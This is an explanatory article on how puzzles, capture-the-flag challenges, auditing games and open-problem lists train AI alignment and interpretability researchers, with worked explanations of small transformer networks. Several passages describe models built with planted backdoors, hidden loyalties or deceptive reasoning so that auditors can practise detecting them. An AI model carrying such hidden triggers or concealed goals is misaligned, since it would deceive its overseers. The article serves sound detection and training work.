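# Puzzles, Auditing Games and Open Problems as Training for AI Alignment Researchers

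## What the exercises are and what a solver needs to know

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and check whether they do. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, probe it, alter it and try to explain what they find. Newcomers often learn how to do this by solving problems that others have set. Some figure out how a tiny neural network works. Others look for a flaw that another team has hidden in a language model, work through a course's coding exercises, or choose a question from a published list of unanswered ones.

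### Many newcomers, few supervisors

In an established science, students learn research from a supervisor over several years, but alignment is too young to have many supervisors. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the shortage in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022). Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation its weights carry out. Nanda called it a very young field, in which good research is hard to learn without a mentor and mentors are hard to find. As a partial remedy, the list gave beginners problems graded by difficulty, with advice, so that they could start on their own.

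The shortage has lasted. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, an organisation that runs a research fellowship in the field. They described plenty of able juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a handful before the quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, which leaves the juniors with nowhere to learn. Teichman presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Still, MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which gives an idea of how much supervision research training takes.

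Universities have begun to help train researchers. Northeastern University (2026) assigned teams of graduate students to mentors from one of its interpretability labs for a semester. But a course like that takes mentors' time whenever it runs, whereas a puzzle takes its author a few days to make, and then anyone can attempt it.

### Six formats

The formats differ in whether the setter knows the answer in advance and whether a program can check a solution. Both properties matter because supervisors are scarce. A solver can discover that a plausible explanation was wrong if somebody knows the answer. When a program does the checking, this takes only minutes and no senior researcher has to read anything.

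| Format | Does the setter know the answer? | Can a program check a solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice puzzle | Yes, at least the task the network was built for | Seldom, because the solution is a written explanation |
| Capture the flag | Yes | Yes |
| Auditing game | Yes | Partly: a person or a language model compares the guess with the hidden property |
| Course exercise | Yes | Often, where the answer is code |
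| Open problem list | No | No |
| Prize problem | Not the best answer | Sometimes |

In a practice puzzle, the solver gets a small trained network and has to explain how it works. One of the monthly puzzles in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for example, is a network that counts the distinct symbols in a row of ten. In a capture-the-flag contest, a format borrowed from computer security, contestants submit something a machine can score. For the three challenges Alejandro Acelas built during a Swiss research fellowship, contestants upload either a function that imitates the network or a file of weights, and a server scores the upload on data they haven't seen. In a course exercise, the learner reproduces a known result step by step, for example by building a working copy of GPT-2, an early language model.

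In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden property and another team investigates the model without being told what the property is. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, has announced a competition in this format, in which blue teams must detect deceptive reasoning without knowing what the red teams have prepared. The investigator can also be an AI system. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to some country. An AI agent questions a model and makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and a second AI system judges whether any guess is correct.

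Nobody yet knows the answers to problems in the last two formats, open-problem lists and prize problems. One problem on Nanda's list is to work out how a one-layer network adds five-digit numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a later, more technical list by researchers from more than a dozen institutions. A prize problem offers money for progress on an unsolved question. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center helped to organise in 2026, offered $100,000 for better ways of predicting a network's average internal values from its weights, without simply running it many times. The organisers did not know the best method, but they could score entries against a reference value. They got this value by running the network on an enormous number of inputs, far more than the rules allowed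 contestants. They set aside $20,000 of the prize money for the entry that most advanced the Center's research, and they also had to read the write-ups to judge that prize.

A puzzle's setter may know only part of the answer. They know which task they trained the network on, but may have no idea how the network does it. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the harder two of the three challenges and warned that these might be beyond current tools. Even the task a network learned can be in doubt. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* argues that one network never learned the rule its setter used to train it.

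### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. The numbers that the calculation produces on its way from an input to an output are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

The calculation runs in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Writing h⁽⁰⁾ for the input, h⁽ˡ⁾ for the activations of layer l and W⁽ˡ⁾ for that layer's table of weights, the whole scheme is

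h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾).

Without the ReLU, any stack of layers would collapse into a single multiplication, and the network could compute nothing except weighted sums.

Reverse-engineering a network means translating its table of weights into an algorithm that a person can state. Suppose a made-up network takes two non-negative numbers, a and b, and has two neurons. The first has weights 1 and −1, so it computes ReLU(a − b). The second has weights 0 and 1, so it computes ReLU(b), which is just b. The output is the sum of the two. For inputs 7 and 4, the neurons give 3 and 4, and for 4 and 7 they give 0 and 7, so the output is 7 both times. The network returns the larger number because the first neuron computes how far a exceeds b, if at all, and the output adds that excess to b.

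Sharkey and colleagues break this kind of work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. A standard tool for the third step is ablation, switching a part off to see what changes. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the little network return b every time. It is still right for 4 and 7 but wrong for 7 and 4, as the explanation predicts.

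If the inputs are 2 and −3, the neurons give 5 and 0, and the network returns 5 instead of the maximum, 2. A setter who had trained it on positive numbers would still believe it finds the maximum, and so would a solver who tried only positive inputs. An answer key that records only the intended task can therefore be wrong about the network. The fault is obvious from the weights, which is much of the appeal of looking inside.

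Ablation can make a component seem less important than it is. Nanda points out that in GPT-2 Small, deleting one important component causes a later one to take over part of its function, which makes the drop in performance smaller.

That component was an attention head, the characteristic part of a transformer. The transformer is the design behind today's language models and most of the puzzles. It cuts its input into tokens (words, fragments of words or single symbols) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Attention heads move information between positions. In a typical language model, a head working on position i scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions aᵢⱼ that add up to one, and adds the following to the list at position i:

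Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, and V is a table of weights that determines what the head copies. Other weights determine the scores. So a solver studying a head has to find out which positions it copies from and what it copies. A transformer usually also has layers of ordinary neurons, like those above, between the attention steps. These layers hold about two thirds of the weights in language models, and some puzzle-setters leave them out for simplicity.

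The difficulty depends heavily on the network's size. Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* analyzes a counting network with two layers of four heads each and 9,600 weights. Of these, 8,192 are in the heads, and the rest turn symbols into lists of numbers and back. Researchers call such a network a toy model. The larger models in AuditBench have some 70 billion weights, about seven million times as many, which is too many to read one by one. In larger models there is also less reason to expect each neuron to have a single job. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation in their review is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and letting the concepts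 overlap.

The entry requirements are modest by comparison. ARENA, a London course, asks applicants to be good at Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. It gives those it accepts about eight hours of preparatory work.

### Two programmes, and the problem of selection

Much of the data on how people do comes from two training programmes. One is ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a bootcamp of four to five weeks for about 30 people, who mostly program in pairs through structured exercises and finish with a week-long project. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview.

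MATS is a fellowship of about 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Each fellow does a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in the field.

That last figure is hard to interpret because of a selection effect. MATS picks its fellows through several rounds that can include interviews, work tests and coding assessments, and people who get through would presumably have done better than average without the fellowship. An employment rate for alumni cannot separate the effect of the programme from any advantage they would have had anyway.

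ARENA's records show how large the second part can be. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth course, held in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished it. Twelve of them had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. By the end, six had confirmed full-time jobs in the field, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course cannot have led to those jobs.

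Single success stories have the same weakness. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle Submission* is by a solver who reached the podium of a puzzle contest with no technical training in the field beyond ARENA's free online material. The material may be very good, or the solver might have done well after reading almost anything.

An exercise can be useful for selecting people even if it teaches them nothing. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed wanted four-week work trials that would screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. The MATS report describes the value of such trials as "purely identification". Security firms also use capture-the-flag results in hiring, which is one reason Acelas gives for copying the format. Because of this selection, a high score or a good job afterwards is weak evidence of learning unless someone also measured what the person could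 do before, or what similar people managed without the exercise.

These exercises work as training only if people can do something afterwards that they could not do before and would not have learned as quickly on their own.

Skills learned on one kind of task also may not transfer to a different kind. A person could become quick at analysing networks with 9,600 weights and still be lost in a model with 70 billion. Set problems also leave out a large part of research, since the setter has already chosen the question. Researchers need judgement, or research taste, to choose problems and next steps before the results are in. Teichman's report describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill to develop and the most elusive.

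The formats may change what people choose to study. Nanda acknowledged picking concrete problems that a beginner could make progress on and leaving out many important but vaguer ones. A newcomer who chooses a first project from such a list also adopts that preference for concrete problems, and may keep it long after the list is out of date.

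## Why solving set problems might teach research

Designers of set problems have given reasons to expect that solving them makes people better at research. Most of these reasons are educated guesses, though psychologists have tested some of the ideas behind them on chess players, musicians and schoolchildren.

### Skills that are hard to describe, and quick feedback

Acelas speculated that capture-the-flag contests work in computer security for two reasons. First, experts struggle to describe their own skills. A security specialist may be unable to list the habits that lead to the discovery of a flaw, but can build a task that is hard to solve without them. Second, the contests have a clear objective. Contestants look for a "flag", a string of text that they recognise on sight, so both they and onlookers can tell when they have succeeded. Acelas thought that many ways of learning interpretability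 lack such an objective.

A task requires a skill only if there is no easier way to solve it. Acelas had to forbid contestants from feeding one network huge batches of inputs, because a brute-force search might have revealed its hidden behaviours without contestants understanding how it worked. Problem setters can't think of every shortcut, and a contestant who finds one they missed gets the same score as one who did the intended work.

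Research rarely has crisp objectives, and Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, built a general argument on this in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023). People improve when they soon find out whether what they did worked. In alignment, a person can hold a wrong idea for years, because respected researchers still disagree about what counts as progress and some of their questions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. If the person works on a puzzle with a known answer, they can discover a mistake the same afternoon. Arnold hoped that people could start with such puzzles, move on to vaguer problems, and end up thinking better even where feedback is poor. The Alignment Forum, where researchers post their work, defines exercises as problems that have solutions or at least a clear feedback loop.

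One of Arnold's readers pointed out that feedback varies in speed, in noise and in richness, meaning how much it tells you. An archer sees within a second or two where the arrow went. A forecaster may wait months, and then learns only whether the event happened. Most puzzles give fast and reliable feedback, but not much of it, since the answer key tells solvers only whether they were right. If a solver succeeds with probability p, learning the result provides on average

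H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at p = ½. Someone who gets 95% of puzzles right gains only 0.29 bits from each result, and so does someone who gets 95% wrong. This is an argument for grading puzzles by difficulty. Solvers can also get more out of each result by writing down their reasoning first, because then they can trace a wrong answer to a particular step.

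### Exercises that use no network

Some alignment exercises are pure mathematics. Scott Garrabrant's *Fixed Points* (2018) has about 30, meant for people who want to work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason and pursue goals. The learner proves theorems about fixed points, values that a function leaves unchanged (f(x) = x). In the simplest case, f is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) cannot be negative and g(1) cannot be positive, so g must equal zero somewhere from 0 to 1, and at that point f(x) = x. Mathematicians use more general theorems of this kind to prove that games have equilibria, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others.

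Garrabrant wrote the exercises because people kept asking which mathematics to study. He did not think the exercises were directly connected to AI safety, but his own thinking relied on fixed points, and he expected the practice to prepare people for research like his. Beginners can easily overlook gaps in their own proofs, so it helps that he encouraged them to work in groups and post their solutions. He did not report what anyone learned from the exercises.

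*Alignment research exercises* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, covers a wider range of topics. Its few dozen questions are meant to help people get better at thinking about alignment, and they range from reinforcement learning (training by reward) to evolution and economics. Ngo rated each one to three stars for difficulty. In one of the easier questions, 1,000 people each have a left shoe, 1,001 people each have a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. The learner has to find the "core", the ways of sharing the money that no group could improve on by trading only among themselves.

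If any one owner of a right shoe is left out, everybody else can still sell 1,000 pairs and claim the full $10,000, so the person left out gets nothing. This argument works for every owner of a right shoe, so none of them gets anything and each owner of a left shoe gets $10, even though only one of the 2,001 shoes is surplus. This exercise fits Ngo's ideal of one that is clearly stated, seems well defined and leads "into interesting depths when explored".

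Other questions on the list have no such tidy answer. One is why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a person's goals while working with them, does not solve the alignment problem. A reader who looked up the answer Ngo had linked to found it very hard to see how it was relevant. Ngo had not tried to solve all the exercises, warned that the star ratings might be well off, and reported no results. Another reader proposed an exercise on investigating the neurons of an unfamiliar network, but Ngo found it too broad because learners would not know where to start or how much progress they were making.

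Arnold tried out his own exercises and reported how they went. The idea dates from 2021, when a colleague suggested that alignment researchers should first prove themselves in a field such as physics, where others can tell whether their thinking is good. Many objected that this would waste months or years. Arnold recalls in *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023) that he then looked for something quicker, before deciding whether to test people's thinking or train it.

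He chose *Thinking Physics*, a book of multiple-choice puzzles that require little formal physics. One asks what happens to the hole in a metal ring when the ring is heated. The hole grows, just as a circle drawn on a solid plate would grow with the plate, because cutting out the disc inside the circle makes no difference. The learner thinks until 95% sure, writes down a probability for each option, checks the answer, and then tries to work out how to have reached it sooner. The aim is to learn to tell when you understand a problem and when you have only run out of doubts.

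Arnold did this for two weeks, about five hours a day, and then got four out of five test questions right. He recalls being wrong more often than right at the start, so he may well have improved. But someone who usually gets 60% of such questions right would score at least four out of five about a third of the time. The test questions also came from the book he had been practising on.

Arnold's other main exercise uses *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which players push blocks around and can change the rules. People normally play it by trial and error. In *Exercise*, Arnold asks players to write out a complete plan before they touch anything, with a probability for each step and a list of possible surprises. They then carry out the plan and go back to planning if it fails. After three serious attempts, they may play as they like. The exercise takes two to three hours. It is meant to teach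 calibration, which means being as confident as your record justifies, and planning for situations where experiments are slow or impossible. When Arnold published the instructions, he had tested them on about six people, including himself, and did not know whether the skills would carry over to the problems he cared about.

In one-to-one sessions, three junior alignment researchers each got stuck, adopted an assumption they had not found plausible because the level looked impossible without it, and gave their plan about a 70% chance of working. Each did this three times, and all nine plans failed, although their estimates implied only about three failures. The game revealed this fault in their judgement within hours but did not correct it that quickly. By the third attempt, the lowest estimate was still 60%.

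In 2024 Arnold ran a four-day workshop that combined puzzles with participants' real plans. According to his *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report*, nine people came and two dropped out. They rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as what they would otherwise have done. Arnold thought nobody had made a major change to a long-term plan, though he wasn't sure one workshop could be expected to do that.

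*Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024) lists skills that Arnold found useful both in puzzles and in his job, including working backwards from the goal and keeping at least three hypotheses in play. His clearest success was beating a reflex game that had defeated him for eight years, which took 40 hours of careful practice. But he had practised the game itself, so this doesn't show that skills carry over from one task to another.

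### What psychologists know about practice and transfer

Arnold took the idea of deliberate practice from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. It means effortful work on exercises designed to improve performance, with feedback on each attempt. In 1993 Ericsson and colleagues argued that differences in practice largely account for differences in people's eventual performance. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues tested this in *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (2014) by pooling studies of chess and music. In each field, practice accounted for about a third of the reliable variation in performance between people.

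The size of the effect depends on what counts as deliberate practice. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* cites a pooled correlation of 0.48 between practice and performance in music, which means practice explains 23% of the variation. Ericsson's defenders think such analyses count too many activities as deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* objects that one of them, covering 88 studies, included any activity deemed "interpretable as" deliberate practice. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* reports that stricter criteria and a correction for measurement error raise the share explained above 50%. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* reviews five meta-analyses and concludes that practice is important but usually leaves most of the variation unexplained.

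Even 23% would be a lot for something a person can choose to do. But these are correlations, and talented people may practise more because it goes well for them. The chess players were also practising chess itself, while someone who solves puzzles to become a researcher is practising one thing to get better at another.

Beginners may also need more help than a bare puzzle gives them. Since the 1980s, John Sweller and other psychologists have found that novices in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. The usual explanation is that searching for a solution takes up the attention they need for learning the method. The advantage shrinks with experience and can reverse. By contrast, Manu Kapur's work on "productive failure" found that students who first struggle with a problem and are then taught the idea often end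 up understanding it better than students who are taught it first. Neither finding supports giving beginners a puzzle without ever explaining the answer. ARENA's step-by-step exercises are closer to worked examples than puzzles are.

Psychologists call it near transfer when training on one task helps with a similar one, and far transfer when the tasks have little obvious in common. The evidence on far transfer is discouraging. *Cognitive Training* combines 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants in all, of programmes that trained people in chess, music, video games or memory tasks. It found near transfer, but far transfer was negligible and disappeared once the analysis allowed for placebo effects and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

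Those programmes were mostly meant to sharpen the mind in general, but a puzzle about neural networks can be useful without doing that. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* identifies nine dimensions along which two tasks can differ and argues against summarising far transfer in a single figure. Working out how a small transformer counts symbols is much closer to interpretability research than working out what happens to a heated ring. The discouraging findings on far transfer therefore count more against Arnold's exercises than against the network puzzles.

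The best support for the feedback argument comes from *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), a review that Arnold commissioned from a writer called niplav. It covers error management training, in which people learning to program or use software get little guidance, and their trainers encourage them to make errors and think about them. In a meta-analysis of 2,183 trainees, this method beat training that discouraged errors by 0.44 standard deviations, which means the average trainee did better than about two thirds of the comparison group. On tasks that required people to adapt what they had learned, the advantage was 0.8 standard deviations, enough to beat nearly four fifths. The advantage appeared only when trainees could clearly tell that they had made an error. However, the trainees were still being tested on the kind of software they had been learning.

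### Solvable, well posed and worth solving

Someone solving a set puzzle knows that it has a solution, that the question is clear, and that somebody thought it worth asking. Researchers have to find such problems themselves, which is a large part of their work. One of Arnold's readers doubted that physics puzzles could train this ability, since somebody else has already formulated the question. The reader gave the example of Charles Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* believing, like almost all naturalists of the time, that species were permanent. Feedback on his answers would not have led him to ask whether species change.

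Another reader expected practice on solved problems to help mainly with other solved problems, but admitted that the physicist Michael Faraday didn't fit this view easily. Faraday had excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question.

Knowing that a solution exists may even encourage a bad habit. The three researchers playing *Baba Is You* reasoned that the level was solvable, and that it could be solved only if their assumption held, so the assumption must be true. The logic was valid and the level was solvable, but they wrongly thought they had ruled out every alternative. A research problem may be impossible with the resources at hand, and then the same reasoning can lead someone to believe whatever would make their plan work. One reader suggested including some unsolvable levels and asking players for either a solution or a proof that none exists.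 This would remove the guarantee, though the setter would still choose the question.

Arnold replied that he was talking about how to train researchers, and that nobody should choose a research question for its quick feedback. He thinks people can practise the parts of a complicated skill separately, as long as they also learn to recognise where each part applies. For example, he learned to cope with problems too big to hold in his head while reading machine-learning papers, by writing everything down or concentrating on one small piece. He then used the same methods for physics puzzles and for teaching.

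Psychologists expect training on one task to transfer to another when the two share components, as *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* explains, although that study reports that the training it tested failed to do so. Network puzzles share a good deal with research. A solver who guesses what an attention head does and then switches it off to check is doing what a researcher does with a larger model. But set puzzles give no practice in choosing the question. Arnold himself called the physics puzzles inadequate, and said he would consider the project a failure if six months of work did not produce much better exercises.

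He also sketched an experiment that could test his reply. A large group would spend a few months on several kinds of hard problem, as different as possible, in a random order for each person. If people who got a problem late in the programme did better on it than people who got it early, practice on the other kinds had probably helped. A control group would skip the programme. Arnold described the plan as fairly expensive, and went on to run workshops instead.

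## Monthly practice puzzles made from small networks

In July 2023 Callum McDougall, who helped create ARENA's curriculum, began setting problems for people who wanted to use the standard tools of mechanistic interpretability with less guidance than the course gives. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects most of the series as a companion to the course's first chapter. For each puzzle, McDougall trained a small transformer on a simple task and published it with a notebook of code for loading it. Solvers usually had until the end of the month to explain how the model worked. McDougall then posted a solution with the next puzzle and named the people who had sent in the best work.

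The first network recognised palindromes. The next found the first character in a string that had not yet been repeated. Others added numbers, sorted lists, or tracked whether a running total was negative, zero or positive. The last, in January 2024, worked out the shift in a Caesar cipher, a code that moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. McDougall set these puzzles for fun and for practice with standard tools, not to produce new findings.

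A solution had to describe which positions each attention head attends to most and what the head copies, with evidence. Solvers could plot the attention, switch off parts of the network, or measure how strongly each part pushes the network towards each possible answer. They could also use their explanation to construct inputs that the network would get wrong, which is a demanding test because someone with a mistaken explanation will rarely predict the right failures. The network for finding unrepeated characters was right only about 99% of the time, and McDougall deliberately left its weaknesses in.

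### How a network adds and how another sorts

When people add two long numbers, they need to know whether each column produces a carry. The obvious method is to add the two digits and see whether the result is at least 10. The network in the September puzzle did something else. As McDougall explained in *Mech Interp Challenge* (October 2023), one of its attention heads attends to whichever of the two digits comes first in this order:

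0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5

That one digit is enough to determine whether there is a carry. If either digit is 0, the sum cannot reach 10. If neither is 0 and one is 9, the sum must reach 10. If there is no 0 or 9 and one digit is 1, the sum is at most 1 + 8 = 9, and the same reasoning applies to each later digit in the list. For example, 7 + 4 has a carry because 7 comes before 4 in the list, while 7 + 2 has none because 2 comes before 7. This method is convenient for a transformer because an attention head is well suited to picking out one position, but a solver who searched only for the method taught in schools would miss it.

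McDougall's own solution did not cover carries that pass through several columns, and McDougall had no time to confirm a guess about how the network computes each digit of the sum. Andy Arditi submitted the best entry, which used Fourier transforms (a way of breaking a pattern into waves) to find the most important directions in the network's weights.

October's sorting network was simpler, with one layer and two heads. It received an unsorted list and produced the sorted version one number at a time. At each step, the current number attended to the smallest number in the list that was larger than itself, and a head copied that number to the output.

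This account is nearly right, but one solver, Vlad K, noticed a problem. When three numbers x < y < z are close together, x often attends more to z than to y, which suggests that the network will skip y, but it still gives the right answer. McDougall's November 2023 *Mech Interp Challenge* post explains that attending to z raises z's score a lot and y's a little, while attending to y raises y's score a lot and slightly lowers z's.

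Some made-up numbers show how this can rescue the answer. Suppose full attention to y would add 10 to the score of y and subtract 2 from that of z, and full attention to z would add 10 to z and 4 to y. If 40% of the attention goes to y and 60% to z, the scores are

y: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

z: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2

and y wins. A solver who looked only at a plot of the attention would have predicted a mistake that the network does not make. The lists that do fool it are those with large gaps between neighbouring numbers, which were rare in its training data.

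The sorting puzzle later became a subject of research, although McDougall had not intended that. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained many versions of the network and recorded how the roles of its heads changed during training. In the standard version, the two heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers, then divided the numbers between them. When the training lists had smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers (2.2 on average instead of about 4.7), one head ended up counteracting the other's copying.

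Researchers had already found attention heads in GPT-2 that suppress copying and make the model less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the suppressing head in the sorting network made that network more confident. They suggest that such heads adjust confidence in whichever direction improves the predictions. So a practice network can be useful for research on larger models, but this isn't evidence about whether the people who solved the puzzle became better researchers.

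### The puzzles return in 2026

David Bau's lab at Northeastern University revived the format in April 2026, crediting McDougall's series as the inspiration. The first puzzle, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), has two networks that find the largest number in a list. The easier one has a single layer and handles numbers from 0 to 9, each as one token. The harder one has two layers and handles numbers up to 99, but it receives the tens and ones as separate tokens, so it has to combine them before comparing numbers. The second puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), closed at the end of May. The lab then took a summer break and announced that a new puzzle would follow in September.

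Solvers submit a notebook with explanations and labelled plots. The lab advises them to explore in one notebook and then write a fresh one for submission that presents results, not "scratch work". This is good practice for writing papers, but it means the published solutions leave out most of the failed attempts, which might be what a beginner most needs to see.

### Working through the counting puzzle

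The May network has 9,600 weights and counts the different symbols, here the letters a to j, in a row of ten. It gets every count from 1 to 10 right on test data. The row sits between a start marker and an end marker, and the network gives its answer at the end marker. It has two layers of four attention heads, but no ordinary neurons and no positional embeddings, the numbers that usually tell a transformer where each token stands. The order of the tokens still matters, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

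A sensible first step is to ask why this task would be difficult for such a network. An attention head computes a weighted average, which is a poor way to count different things. In a row of nine a's and one b, an even average consists mostly of a, but the answer is 2. The network therefore needs a way to detect whether a letter is present, however often it occurs. Solvers practice working out what the design makes easy or hard before they read any weights.

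Enouen presents the solution one mechanism at a time, so the write-up may not follow the order of discovery. The mechanism for the letter b is the simplest, and it is visible in the attention patterns. One head in the second layer attends to b whenever the row contains one, and otherwise to the start marker.

This solves the problem of repeated letters. Suppose, to simplify, that the head copies the number 1 from a b and 0 from the start marker. With a single b, the result is 1. With three b's, each gets a third of the attention, and the result is

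⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 = 1.

If there is no b, it is 0. In the real network, the head copies a list of numbers that shifts the scores of the possible answers up by one, but the principle is the same. Another head does much the same for f. Reading attention patterns is one of the first skills interpretability courses teach, and here it is enough to suggest a hypothesis.

The hypothesis is that the four heads in the second layer divide the alphabet among them and that their contributions add up. One head handles b, one handles f, one handles a, d, g and h, and one handles c, e, i and j. In the row b a g a c e c b f a, the heads for b and f contribute 1 each. The third head contributes 2, for a and g, and the fourth contributes 2, for c and e. The total is 6, which is correct.

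If this is right, disabling the third head should lower the answer for this row by about 2 and change nothing for a row without a, d, g or h. Enouen tested such predictions by replacing each head's output with an average value. Accuracy fell to 0% on rows that contained the head's letters and stayed at 100% on the others. The answer dropped by about the number of different letters in the head's group.

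The skill in this step is designing a control. Accuracy would also fall to 0% if the head were important to the whole calculation, so the control uses rows without the head's letters to rule that out.

A test like this shows that a head matters for certain letters, but not how it counts them. For a, d, g and h, the counting starts in the first layer, where each of the four heads handles one letter. After an a appears, every later letter except b and f attends to it and picks up a trace of it. These traces accumulate, so the last position without a b or f has a trace of every letter in the group that has appeared so far. In the example row, that position is the final a, which has traces of a and g. The third head in the second layer then reads these traces.

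Enouen checked this by overriding the network's attention. Forcing the third head to attend to the last such position gave 100% accuracy, while forcing it to attend to the first gave 0.2%. This is stronger evidence than a plot showing that the head attends more to late positions, since a head can attend to a position without the network depending on the information there. The skill being practiced is choosing an intervention that tests the specific claim.

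The letters c, e, i and j use a stranger mechanism, and it takes some linear algebra to see it. When a head decides how much attention the answer marker should give to another position, it uses the score

s = q · k,

where q is a list of numbers computed at the answer marker (the query), k is a list computed at the other position (the key), and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When the row contains none of these four letters, the fourth head has a score of 19.2 for the start marker. Attention to the start marker pushes the answer towards low counts.

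At the answer marker, each head in the first layer picks up one of the four letters if it is present. The head's output changes q in almost exactly the opposite direction to the original q, so each letter cancels part of it. The score for the start marker drops to 11.6 with one of these letters in the row, 8.9 with two, 6.3 with three and 3.6 with four. As the push towards low counts weakens, the answer rises by about one for each letter.

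The first letter lowers the score by 7.6 and each of the others lowers it by only about 2.7, although every letter adds about one to the answer. This is probably because the share of attention depends exponentially on the scores, so while the start marker has nearly all the attention, its score can fall a long way before much attention moves elsewhere.

The network makes no mistakes on the test data, so any correct method of counting different letters would give the same outputs. Evidence that it uses this particular method therefore has to come from examining and intervening on its internals, which makes a perfect network good practice for causal testing. A network with known errors gives practice at predicting which inputs it will get wrong.

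The division of the alphabet also has precedents in the earlier puzzles. In McDougall's network for finding unrepeated characters, one head in the second layer handled a and c, and the other two handled four letters each. The sorting network divided its numbers between its two heads. Someone who had worked through the 2023 series would have had a good first guess in May 2026. This would be near transfer, probably the most direct benefit a series of similar puzzles can offer.

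### Three challenges that a machine can score

Because a server scores the entries to the three challenges by Acelas, each one came with rules against the shortcuts that Acelas could foresee.

In the first challenge, contestants repair one of McDougall's palindrome networks, which has two layers of two heads each. Acelas set all the weights of one head to zero, and contestants have to work out what is missing and write in suitable weights by hand. They may not use gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors. With it, they could retrain the head without learning anything about how the network works.

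Contestants also may not look at the original weights, which McDougall had made public. Copying them would not earn full marks, because the original network misclassified some sequences and a well-designed replacement head can make it classify every sequence correctly. Contestants may read McDougall's explanation of the network if they are lost, but Acelas warned that this makes the challenge much easier.

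The network in the second challenge has three layers of four heads. On short inputs, it adds binary numbers of one or two digits, written backwards, so that 3 + 1 = 4 appears as 11 + 10 = 001. Contestants have to predict its outputs for numbers of up to seven digits. They have all the weights, but may not run the network on inputs longer than nine tokens or do the same calculation by multiplying out the weights.

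Acelas trained the network to switch from adding to a different but related task on long inputs, because the rule would be pointless if anyone could guess what the network does there. Contestants have to find evidence of that second task in the weights. AI safety researchers would similarly like to use a large model's internals to predict how it will behave in untested situations. The puzzle is much easier in one respect, because contestants know that the network's behavior will change.

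For the third challenge, Acelas planted five kinds of backdoor, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The network has four layers of four heads and reads twelve numbers. It normally copies every other number to its output, but when the input fits one of five hidden patterns, it copies from different positions. In a made-up example from Acelas, the network copies the first three and the last three numbers when all twelve are multiples of 3. If even one number breaks the pattern, the network copies every other number as usual.

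Each pattern covers about 10,000 possible inputs, and together they make up less than 0.001% of the total. To prevent a brute-force search for them, Acelas set a rough limit of a thousand inputs at a time. A random batch of that size has less than a 1% chance of containing even one backdoor input:

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01.

Contestants could still run many batches, which is presumably why Acelas banned the method itself and offered the limit only as a rule of thumb. The scoring adds some protection by using several hundred randomly chosen inputs for each pattern, so a contestant who has found a few examples still needs to work out what they have in common. Acelas chose patterns that would be hard to spot from examples.

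The server receives only the uploaded file, so it cannot detect whether someone used gradient descent or ran ten million inputs overnight, and compliance depends on participants' honesty. This is a small problem when people practise for their own benefit, since cheating would only spoil the exercise, but it would be serious if employers used the scores to choose candidates.

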